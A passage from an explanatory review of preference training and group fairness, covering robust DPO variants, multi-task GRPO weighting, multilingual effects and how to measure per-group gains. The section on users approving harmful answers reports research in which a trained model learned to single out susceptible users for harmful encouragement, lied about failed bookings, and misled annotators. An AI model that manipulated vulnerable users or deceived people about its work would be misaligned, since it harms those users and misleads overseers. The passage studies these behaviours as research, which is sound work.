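P is the recorded data, Q is any altered version of it, and the radius ρ limits how much Q may differ from P. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) mainly uses total variation distance, the share of the weight that must move to turn P into Q. For each batch of training data, its algorithm finds the worst permitted weights and updates the model with them.

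In the earlier example, the majority makes 80% of the choices and always favours one answer, while the minority makes 20% and always favours the other. Ordinary DPO leaves the majority with a loss of 0.22 and the minority with 1.61. If ρ is 0.2, the worst-case reweighting moves a fifth of the total weight to the minority's choices, so the mix becomes 60/40 and the losses become 0.51 and 0.92. The minority's loss is lower than under ordinary DPO but still above its starting value of 0.693. At ρ = 0.3, the mix is 50/50 and both losses stay at 0.693.

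The same reasoning applies to any group that is large enough. If a group supplies a share s of the data, its own data lie within a distance of 1 − s of the whole dataset, so a radius of 1 − s covers the group even if no one has identified it. As with GR-DPO, the exact solution then keeps every covered group's training loss at or below 0.693, though a lower loss doesn't ensure better answers.

Guaranteeing coverage of a small group takes a large radius. A ρ of 0.2 is guaranteed to cover a group only if it makes up at least 80% of the data, and a group that makes up 20% needs a ρ of 0.8 for the same guarantee. A smaller radius can be enough when the groups have similar data. In the opening example, where the two groups' choices overlap, the distance between the minority's data and the full dataset is 0.37, so a ρ of 0.37 is enough.

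Mandal and colleagues tested several radii on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using 400,000 preference pairs. The table adds to their results the smallest group that each radius is certain to cover. The reward models' scores are from RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and the DPO models' scores are from two datasets outside the training data.

| ρ | Smallest group certain to be covered | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
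|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 100% | 72.3 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 72.7 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 72.9 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 61.0 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 56.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 54.1 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | Any | 46.4 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The reward model improved slightly as the radius ρ increased to 0.2 and then quickly got worse, so it was least accurate at the settings that would protect a minority. Robust DPO worked at a larger radius, and at 0.8 it beat ordinary DPO on both outside datasets. The researchers designed the method for changes in the kinds of prompt a model receives and didn't measure results for groups of people.

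In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) test a case closer to that of users whose tastes are neglected in training. They trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO's performance dropped as the preferences changed, while their two robust versions stayed stable. KLDPO gives more weight to preference pairs with high loss, and WDPO penalises models whose loss would change sharply if the examples changed slightly.

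They also trained larger models on preferences generated by a reward model and ran standard ability tests. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. These tests measure general ability, not whether any group of users would prefer the answers.

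### Minorities and mistakes look alike

Robust training has no way to separate unusual preferences from errors. If the 20% in the 80/20 example were careless clicks by people who actually prefer the majority's answer, the losses and weights would be the same, and at ρ = 0.3 the model would give up an improvement that everyone wanted. Hard examples cause the same problem as noisy groups do in GR-DPO, because part of their loss is unavoidable.

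KLDPO makes each pair's weight proportional to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ makes the reweighting stronger. With τ at 0.1, one of the values Xu and colleagues used, a pair with a loss of 0.9 gets 148 times the weight of a pair with a loss of 0.4. Zhu, Liu and colleagues warn in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) that a few mislabelled examples can dominate training in this way.

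DoRA trains classifiers to estimate how closely each answer resembles those that people preferred, and gives less weight to examples that score badly. Adding it to DPO raised the win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.8% to 75.4% for Mistral-7B. But the classifiers learn from everyone's choices pooled together. If most people reject the kind of answer a minority likes, DoRA could treat the minority's choices as bad data and remove the protection that robust training was supposed to provide. Linking each person's choices would help, since an unusual taste is more likely to recur than a careless click.

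Robust training may also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in their robust models' parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while ordinary DPO achieves n^(−1/2). Halving the error bound would therefore take 16 times as much data for the robust models, compared with four times as much for DPO. The slower rate may come from the proof rather than the method. Sahu and Wells (*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, 2026) prove the faster rate for their own robust algorithms under simplified assumptions, and they say the same argument works for WDPO and KLDPO.

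### When badly served users leave

Researchers used label-free robust training for fairness before applying it to preference data. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues studied services that retrain on data from their current users. People who get poor results are more likely to leave, so their group supplies less of the next round's data, and the next model serves that group even worse. This cycle can widen a small initial disadvantage and make an initially fair model unfair.

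To illustrate the loop with numbers, suppose the opening example starts with 80 majority users and 20 minority users. After each round of pooled training, the fraction of each group that stays equals its average reward, and 16 new majority users and 4 new minority users arrive. The minority's average reward is 0.24 in the first round, and its share of users then falls to 10%. Its reward falls to 0.18 in the second round and 0.15 in the third. In the long run, the minority makes up about 4% of users, even though it always makes up a fifth of the newcomers.

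Hashimoto and colleagues proposed robust training to limit the loss of every group above a chosen size in each round, without knowing who belongs to it. They proved that this can stop the loop in cases where average-loss training makes it worse, and it improved satisfaction among minority users in a text autocomplete task. The experiments by Mandal and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues used fixed datasets, so they don't test whether robust training would stop dissatisfied users from leaving a language model.

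Protecting the minority's share can leave a service with far fewer users. In the example, a model that gave both groups a reward of 0.50 would keep the minority at 20%, but the service would shrink to 40 users, 8 of them from the minority. Under pooled training, the service would settle at about 119 users, with fewer than 5 from the minority. A company that tracked only its total number of users would choose pooled training.

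## Tasks and subject areas as groups

When the groups are tasks, missing group labels are rarely a problem, because the prompt shows what kind of task it is. Prompts from different tasks don't overlap, and the right answer to a logic puzzle doesn't conflict with the right answer to a chemistry question. With enough capacity and training, one model could therefore do as well as possible on every task at once, just as a model that sees each user's group can give every group its preferred answers.

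Tasks compete because they share the model's parameters and a limited amount of training. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) distinguishes conflicting gradients from too little practice on hard tasks as causes of uneven progress in simulated control tasks.

A model can do poorly on a task because it has had too little practice, even when no gradients conflict. Suppose a model starts at 0% accuracy on two tasks, and practice on one has no effect on the other. After n steps of practice on each task, its accuracy is 1 − e^(−n/100) on the easy task and 1 − e^(−n/400) on the hard one.

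| Steps on the easy task | Steps on the hard task | Easy task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 86% | 39% | 63% |
| 80 | 320 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 320 | 1,280 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

With 400 training steps in total, equalising performance on the two tasks lowers the easy task's score by 31 points compared with splitting the steps evenly, but both tasks still score far above their starting level. Four times as much training removes most of this trade-off.

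Most of the evidence on tasks as groups comes from problems with checkable answers, not from people's preferences. Accuracy has a fixed zero and the same units for every task, but estimated rewards have neither. The lessons about dividing training effort carry over to preference data, since a model also learns different user groups' preferences at different speeds and with shared parameters. These experiments can't show what happens when groups want different answers to the same prompt.

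### Prompts that give no gradient

In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh and colleagues start from ordinary GRPO, which maximises the average reward when applied to several tasks at once. A large gain on one task can therefore make up for no progress on another.

GRPO also learns at different rates from different tasks, because a prompt has no effect on the model if its sampled answers are all right or all wrong. When each of n answers is right with probability p, the chance of this is

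p^n + (1 − p)^n.

If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that eight independent answers are all correct or all wrong is under 1% when p is 0.5 but 66% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. A task that the model nearly always fails therefore provides little training signal.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these zero-gradient prompts and draws replacements. This fills the batch but favours tasks with fewer discards. If a developer samples two tasks equally and DAPO discards 80% of the prompts from one and 20% from the other, the first task supplies only a fifth of the remaining prompts.

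Exact ties are less likely when a reward model scores the answers, because its scores vary continuously. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so it would amplify tiny, meaningless score differences between nearly equal answers.

### Why worst-task weights collapse

Ramesh and colleagues first consider maximising the average reward while keeping the gap between any two tasks within ε. As with the parity constraints described earlier, a model could satisfy this by getting worse at its best task. Their relaxed version avoids the problem:

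max over π of min over z of Σ z_k J_k + (ε/2) · Σ |z_k − 1/K|.

Here J_k is the reward on task k, K is the number of tasks, and the weights z_k are non-negative and sum to one. For a given model, the inner minimum works out as

(1/K) · Σ min(J_k, J_min + ε),

where J_min is the lowest task reward. Any reward more than ε above the lowest adds nothing to the objective, but it never counts against the model. If ε is zero, only the worst task matters.

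Strict worst-task training puts nearly all the weight on one task. In a three-task run, the weight stayed on one task until another became the worst, and an arithmetic task called Countdown got almost no weight after the early steps. Corrado and colleagues add that such training is unstable because the worst task keeps changing, and that a task's score is unreliable when the model has had almost no training on it.

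GRPO's loss is also unsuitable for setting the weights in the way group DRO does, because it can be zero both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong. Ramesh and colleagues therefore use the task's actual reward and combine it with a measure of recent progress:

s_k = I_k + λJ_k.

I_k is the change in the task's GRPO objective over the latest step, and λ sets the importance of the current reward. Tasks with a low s_k gain weight. Suppose task A has a reward of 0.30 and has just improved by 0.05, while task B has a reward of 0.40 and has stalled. With λ at 0.2, s_k is 0.11 for A and 0.08 for B, so B gains weight even though its reward is higher. With λ at 1.2, s_k is 0.41 for A and 0.48 for B, so A gains weight.

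A task that the model can't learn would still receive weight, because its reward is low and isn't improving. Noisy groups cause the same problem in GR-DPO. Corrado and colleagues instead measure each task's shortfall from a target, ideally the best achievable score. A task that has reached that score then has no shortfall, even if the score is low. They usually estimate the target from the best score so far, which can be too low if training has stalled.

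Simply pulling the weights back towards equality is less effective. It prevented the collapse in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, but in the nine-task test, worst-task accuracy fell below DAPO's when the pull was strong.

### Turning weights into training

The second part of the method, which its inventors call MT-GRPO, is a ratio-preserving sampler. It makes each task's share of the useful prompts match its weight:

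1. Use the task weights to decide how many useful prompts each task should supply.
2. Sample more prompts from tasks with many discards, multiplying each task's sampling weight by 1 / (1 − its discard rate), up to a cap of 5.
3. Generate answers and discard the prompts that give no gradient.
4. Draw more prompts for any task that is short, until the batch has the right mix or the sampler reaches its limit on rounds.

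In the example with discard rates of 80% and 20%, the multipliers are 5 and 1.25, so the sampler would draw 80% of its prompts from the first task. The two tasks would then supply equal numbers of useful prompts.

The main experiments used Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model must find a calculation that reaches a target number. Zebra puzzles require logical deduction, and ARC problems require inferring a rule from three examples. The table shows the separate effects of the weights and the sampler when the model trained on medium-difficulty versions of all three, and its last column is derived from the other two.

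| Method | Worst task | Average of all three | Average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% | 62.9% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% | 44.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% | 71.5% |
| GRPO with equal weights and the sampler | 54.6% | 68.9% | 76.1% |

Adaptive weights alone raised accuracy on the worst task by about 12 points but lowered the average of the other two by 18. The weights gave ARC a mean share of about 80%, but ARC made up only about 45% of the batch after the discards. The sampler with equal weights did better than DAPO on both the worst task and the average. Adding adaptive weights to the sampler raised worst-task accuracy by about 4 points, to 58.8%.

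The full method took about 10% longer per step than DAPO but needed fewer steps. With λ at 0.2, it reached 50% worst-task accuracy in 38.6 hours, compared with 98.0 hours for DAPO.

### Nine tasks and larger models

The nine tasks were easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle. At λ = 1.2, the strongest worst-task emphasis tested, MT-GRPO reached 46.3% accuracy on its worst task, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Its lead over DAPO is uncertain because each task had only 200 test puzzles. If the model tries each puzzle once, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

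As λ rose from 0.1 to 1.2, worst-task accuracy increased and average accuracy fell. The milder settings, 0.1 and 0.3, shifted effort towards slowly improving tasks, which were mostly the hard ones, so hard tasks did better than under DAPO and easy tasks did worse.

Ramesh and colleagues also report the average percentage change in each task's accuracy relative to DAPO. This measure weights gains more heavily on tasks with low scores. If one task rises from 10% to 15% and another falls from 90% to 80%, the average relative change is +19%, even though average accuracy drops by 2.5 points.

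A further test used Qwen2.5-7B, trained on mathematics, ARC, and chemistry and physics questions. Accuracy on ARC, the worst-performing task, was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO, 33.1% with MT-GRPO at λ = 0.05, and 37.6% with MT-GRPO at λ = 0.2. Here too, the higher λ lowered average accuracy.

Another experiment used OLMo-3, also a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on questions from biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. MT-GRPO's accuracy on the worst subject was 45.8%, higher than any competing method's. For several of the other methods, accuracy on the worst subject peaked and then declined before training ended. The comparison doesn't fully show this decline because it used each method's best checkpoint.

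### Below DAPO or below the starting model

The easy tasks' losses in the nine-task test are relative to DAPO. Accuracy on those tasks may still have risen well above the starting model's, as it did on the easy task in the 400-step example. The paper's text and appendices don't state the starting model's accuracy on each task, so the comparison with DAPO can't show that training reduced accuracy on any of them.

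The appendix shows that training on one task can undo progress on another. When the model was trained on the three puzzle families one after another, accuracy on earlier families fell once training moved to the next, and the size of the drop depended on the order. Training on all nine tasks at once with MT-GRPO gave a better worst-task result than the best sequential run, 46.3% against 41.1%. But a drop from an earlier peak doesn't mean that accuracy ended below its starting level.

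The method does not prevent a task from ending below its original accuracy. The improvement signal I_k compares a task with its own result one step earlier, so a task can improve on the latest step while remaining below where it started. The theoretical objective includes a KL penalty, but the experiments set its coefficient to zero. The method also does not protect tasks outside the training mixture.

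Protecting every task would require the lowest-gain objective described earlier, with gains measured in accuracy. A task that fell from 70% to 69% would then need protection, even if another task was still at 10%.

### Grouping problems by difficulty

A developer can also form groups from the model's own results. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort problems into ten groups by how often at least one of eight sampled answers is correct. A problem moves to another group as the model's success rate on it changes. The method keeps a running average of each group's loss and gives more weight to groups with higher losses.

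In a small MATH benchmark test that Panaganti and colleagues call a "toy" study, GRPO had a worst-group accuracy of 33.9%. A version of group DRO that used problem classes reached 37.7%, but its weights collapsed onto about 12 groups. With the running average, accuracy reached 39.6% and the weights stayed spread over about 24 groups. These groups were presumably fixed categories of problem, since the method's difficulty scale has only ten groups. The 2-point difference between the two robust versions is weak evidence that the broader spread of weights caused the improvement.

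Difficulty groups are less suited to a guarantee that no group gets worse. If the model's performance on a problem declines, the problem moves to a harder group, and the group it leaves may look no worse. A developer would have to track the same problems throughout training to see the decline.

The weights didn't always favour the hardest problems either. Early in training, they favoured problems that the model solved more often than the typical training problem. The zero-gradient effect could explain this, because GRPO's loss doesn't reliably indicate difficulty when every answer is wrong. Focusing on problems the model can sometimes solve may help it learn efficiently, but that isn't the same as helping the worst-off group.

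Even so, the method beat GRPO on all six benchmarks for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using each run's best checkpoint. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 63.7% with the method and 56.3% with GRPO. These results, too, compare the method with another training method rather than with the starting model.

Panaganti and colleagues got similar gains by changing how many answers the model samples for each group instead of changing the weights. The average stayed at four per prompt, but a group could get between 2 and 12. In their theory, each group's number of samples is proportional to the square root of the variance of its training signal, so a group with four times the variance gets twice as many. Extra samples also make zero-gradient prompts less common. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time,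 all its answers get the same result 81% of the time with four samples and 54% of the time with twelve.

### Helpfulness and safety

Preference data can also divide into domains, such as helpfulness and safety, and training for one can worsen performance on the other. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) found that models' general abilities tended to decline as the amount of safety data grew.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) measured such changes against the starting models. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters carried out simulated tasks with software tools, and AI evaluators scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. In one task, a user asked for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much. Before training, one of the models guessed a dose and entered it in the records, scoring 3 for helpfulness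 and 1 for safety. After DPO on safety, it asked for the dose, scoring 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

Across all the training runs, models that gained more in safety tended to lose more in helpfulness (R² = 0.77). Choosing training pairs by the average of the two scores followed the same trend and didn't produce a clear gain in both. The trade-off wasn't inevitable, because the two scores were almost unrelated in the training data (R² = 0.01), which included many attempts that were both safe and helpful.

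The order of training also mattered. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after training for helpfulness, while almost none of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training. Plaut cautions that the study covers one benchmark and that the combined objective had far fewer training pairs. Safety and helpfulness also apply to the same answer, so they can conflict more directly than two tasks with separate prompts.

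### Several languages

Languages are closer to separate tasks, and training in one often helps another. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study using checkable problems, found that training in French raised accuracy on French problems by 25.6 points, while training only in Spanish raised accuracy on those problems by 24.6 points. Swahili and Telugu benefited less from training in other languages. *ATLAS* (2025), which studied the earlier stage when models learn from raw text, found that related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese help each other. But Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer, where training on one task or language worsens results on another, with every other language tested.

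Negative transfer can also occur in preference training. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), length-adjusted win rates fell for English in the second round of training but rose for the other languages. The paper suggests that length preferences had carried over from the other languages and didn't suit English. The English drop is relative to the first round, so it doesn't establish that English did worse than in the starting model.

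In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compare performance in each language before and after DPO. They trained EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model, either on one language at a time or on seven together. The table gives the change in average test score, in points.

| Language | Trained on that language alone | Trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| German | +1.0 | +1.2 |
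| English | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.9 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −1.3 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Joint training changed the Spanish result from a loss to a gain and the Italian result from a gain to a loss. Five of the seven languages scored higher than the starting model, so sharing a model helped more often than it hurt. The average across languages rose by 0.4 points, which would hide the loss in Italian. However, the Italian score combines only three tests, and the changes are small.

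Results were more favourable for open-ended answers. Two AI judges preferred the jointly trained EuroLLM to the starting model in all seven languages, including Italian, where its win rates were 54.5% and 53.9%. For a smaller model, aya-3B, one judge found gains in every language, but with the other, the trained model's win rate was only 49.3% in Danish and 47.4% in English. The preference labels came from a reward model trained on English preferences, so the gains don't show that Danish or Italian speakers would prefer the new answers.

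## Measuring who gains and who loses

Most experiments on group fairness compare one training method with another, or use an AI judge in place of people from the groups themselves. To find out whether preference training made every group better off, a developer would need people from each group to compare the model's answers before and after training.

### Designing the test

The test measures the fine-tuned model's win rate against the reference model for each group. Both models answer the same prompts, and raters see the two answers in random order without knowing which model wrote which. A tie counts as half a win. A group's gain is its win rate minus 50 percentage points, and a 95% interval around it shows how much of the gain could be due to chance.

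If every group judges the same answers, any difference between their win rates comes from the raters. But groups also ask different questions, and a shared list of prompts may leave out the ones on which a group loses. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, let participants choose their own topics. Each message went to two anonymous models at once, and after at least three exchanges the participant picked the better model or declared a tie. A developer could run the same experiment to compare the reference model with the fine-tuned one.

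The developer should name the groups before seeing any results, because if users are divided in enough ways, some group will show a loss by chance. Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum reporting standard that includes how researchers found participants, how they collected judgements, and the size and uncertainty of every group's result.

### How many comparisons a group needs

Suppose a group's true win rate after training is 47%. A test with 80% power detects a loss of that size four times out of five. The number of comparisons it needs is about

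n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is 0.5 and d is the 3-point loss, or 0.03. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. The answer is about 2,200 comparisons by members of that group. If the group makes up 5% of users, a random sample would need about 44,000 comparisons to include that many, so it is much cheaper to recruit members of the group directly.

| True win rate | Comparisons from the group | Random comparisons, if the group is 5% of users | Comparisons per group when testing 22 groups |
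|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 800 | 16,000 | 1,500 |
| 47% | 2,200 | 44,000 | 4,200 |
| 49% | 20,000 | 390,000 | 38,000 |

The last column corrects for testing many groups. With 22 independent groups and no real change in any of them, testing each at the 5% level would flag at least one group 68% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, which nearly doubles the sample each group needs.

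Showing that every group gained is harder than finding one that lost, because every group's confidence interval for its win rate must lie above 50%. This test needs no correction for testing many groups, since a single failure defeats the claim, but the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of groups. If all 22 groups had a true win rate of 53% and made 2,200 comparisons each, the chance that all of them would pass would be under 1%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 5,100 comparisons per group, or 112,000 in total. A developer could instead test the weaker claim that no group's win rate is below 47%, which would take about 1,300 comparisons per group for the same true win rates and the same 80% chance.

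These figures hold only if every comparison is independent. If each person makes ten comparisons and the correlation between one person's choices is 0.1, the required number nearly doubles.

Published experiments are often far smaller. Chakraborty and colleagues measured minority win rates of 45% to 46% on 50 prompts, enough to reliably detect a fall to about 30%. Petrova and colleagues collected 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons from each of 22 groups. That would be about enough to detect a 3-point loss between two models, but they spread the comparisons over 28 models, which form 378 pairs.

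A representative panel of raters doesn't solve the problem either. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) selected 145 raters to match US adults on seven characteristics, as organisers do for a citizens' assembly. A separate representative panel had drawn up 75 principles, and Llama models trained on the 145 raters' choices followed these better than models trained on the choices of all available raters. But a group with 5% of the population would have only about seven members on such a panel. The principles also represent the public as a whole, so following them more closely doesn't show which groups gained.

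### Training on one group's feedback

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how a model changes when its feedback comes from one group instead of another. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The responses came from a language model without safety filtering, so that raters would see both offensive and acceptable text.

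The groups rated the same responses differently. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If half of women's ratings of a response were above a given toxicity level, about 45% of men's would be. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than White participants', and conservatives' were 27% higher than liberals'. Members of the same group also disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44.

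The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models without safety filters, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. In each comparison, the two groups supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness. The table gives the average difference across the seven models.

| Source of feedback | Quality | Difference | p-value |
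|---|---|---|---|
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

How the ratings were handled affected toxicity more than whose ratings were used. Training on every individual toxicity rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 from the untrained models' level, while training on the majority's rating of each response lowered it by 0.158. The difference of 0.084 is more than twice the effect of using women's feedback instead of men's. Keeping every rating gives the model more data, but that can't fully explain the difference, because averaging the ratings of each response lowered toxicity almost as much (0.229). Training only on responses on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039.

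When Ali and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings of one quality, the models did not differ significantly in the other quality they tested. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). They conclude that a group's feedback can change one quality without unintended changes in another. However, this result compares the trained models only with each other. In another of their experiments, training on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068 over the untrained models, close to the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness itself. Training on one quality therefore did affect the other, possibly by a similar amount whichever group supplied the ratings.

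The study can't show whether any group preferred the model trained on its own feedback, because the groups never rated the trained models. Models trained on Black participants' feedback scored lower for emotional awareness, but GPT-4o-mini assigned those scores, and Black and White participants had judged the same responses differently. A model could score lower with this AI judge and still better suit the people whose feedback trained it. Two human experts checked 50 of the judge's scores and agreed with 85% of them, but their agreement doesn't show how well the judge represents each group.

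### Dialects, languages and national opinions

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at successive stages of training. It measured accuracy and agreement with surveys rather than users' choices. One of the stages is supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which produces the reference model for preference training.

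In the test of English dialects, the models read transcripts of a guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers and had to name the secret word. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was about 5% for Llama and 8% for Mistral in all three dialects. The table shows how many percentage points supervised fine-tuning added to Mistral's accuracy.

| Model after supervised fine-tuning | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
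|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Results improved for all three dialects, but the gap between them grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points in the fully trained models. Measured against the starting point, no dialect lost from this step, but the result would fail a parity constraint.

Preference training had a much smaller effect. Turning Mistral SFT into Zephyr significantly raised accuracy on American English. Turning OpenChat into Starling made no significant difference, although measured accuracy fell most for Nigerian English. The study is therefore weak evidence that preference training itself harmed speakers of any dialect.

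The results for languages were mostly positive, even though the developers intended the models mainly for English. In a reading test in nine languages, no model did significantly worse in any language after fine-tuning. In a second test, which required finding the answer in a passage, Zephyr did significantly worse in six of the nine, and every model got worse in Bengali. Ryan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English, while about 13% of those for Tülu, one of the models that improved in most languages, were in other languages. Only 71 of Tülu's examples were in Bengali.

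One study of national opinions used 245 survey questions with answers from seven countries. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerian respondents 2.5 points more than with Americans. The finished chat model agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. The gap in agreement between Americans and Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points in favor of Americans, and the gap between Americans and Chinese respondents grew from 1.4 to 3.1. These figures are differences between countries, so agreement with Nigerians could have fallen or could have risen less than agreement with Americans.

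Biased rewards don't always produce a biased model. Starling's reward model ranked countries much as Americans do in opinion polls, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.93 for two different years. The language model trained with those rewards hardly learned the ranking, probably because few of its training prompts involved opinions about countries. Someone who audited only the reward model would have wrongly expected the language model to learn the ranking too.

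The models in this study date from 2023, and current models may have different gaps. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) isolated the effect of DPO across languages and found both gains and losses.

### When users approve of harmful answers

Win rates measure what people prefer, which may differ from what is good for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users described personal problems, and a susceptible minority gave positive feedback when the model encouraged choices that would hurt them.

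Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from background details and give them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This can happen without the developer supplying group labels, because the model earns the most reward by treating the two kinds of user differently.

The susceptible users' approval rose as the answers became worse for them, so a win rate based on their choices would show a gain. Lowest-gain training and minimum floors would have the same weakness if they relied on this feedback. To detect the harm, a developer would need another measure, such as users' later wellbeing or an outside review of their conversations.

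Averages can miss harm to a small group. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 2% of users. A model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse on public tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Using another AI model to remove problematic conversations from the training data often helped. In a booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking.

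The result shows that a model can learn to target a small group of users, but not how often this happens in real products. Harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers and ran no experiments with real users. They cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about whether answers were correct. That study supports the general mechanism, but it didn't test whether a model will single out a small group.

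### Tests of released models

Petrova and colleagues at the recruitment company Prolific provide evidence that groups prefer different released models. They collected judgements from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

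How often participants picked a winner also depended on what they were asked to judge. They declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Ratings from a single conversation may therefore be a poor way to tell whether a group is getting less safe answers.

Users can miss some differences in how a model treats groups because they see only their own answers. If the model recommends a lower salary to a woman than to a man, she might still rate its answer highly. Finding the difference requires asking the model the same question on behalf of several groups. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) compares models' answers across identity groups, using 132 questions about politically charged facts and 100 about salaries. For salaries, it measures how often the recommended amount for one group, such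 as women, differs significantly from the amount for a reference group, such as men.

Developers sometimes publish results by country. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends tests that Google reported in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour related to public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Such tests can show whether a released model poses different risks in different countries, but isolating the effect of preference training would also require testing its reference model.

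None of these three studies reports how members of each user group judged a model before and after preference training. Outsiders can run that test only if the developer gives them access to the reference model. Ryan and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the two stages of fine-tuning for Llama 2's chat model because Meta hadn't released the intermediate version. They also note that OpenAI reported its annotators' demographics for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, but that most later datasets of human-written preferences omit them.

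### Simulated raters and AI judges

Recruiting thousands of people from every group is expensive, so researchers often use language models to simulate them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, describe a growing body of work by researchers who see substantial promise in training models with simulated users. Simulation also helps researchers check whether a method recovers known preferences, as with the scripted raters in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*.

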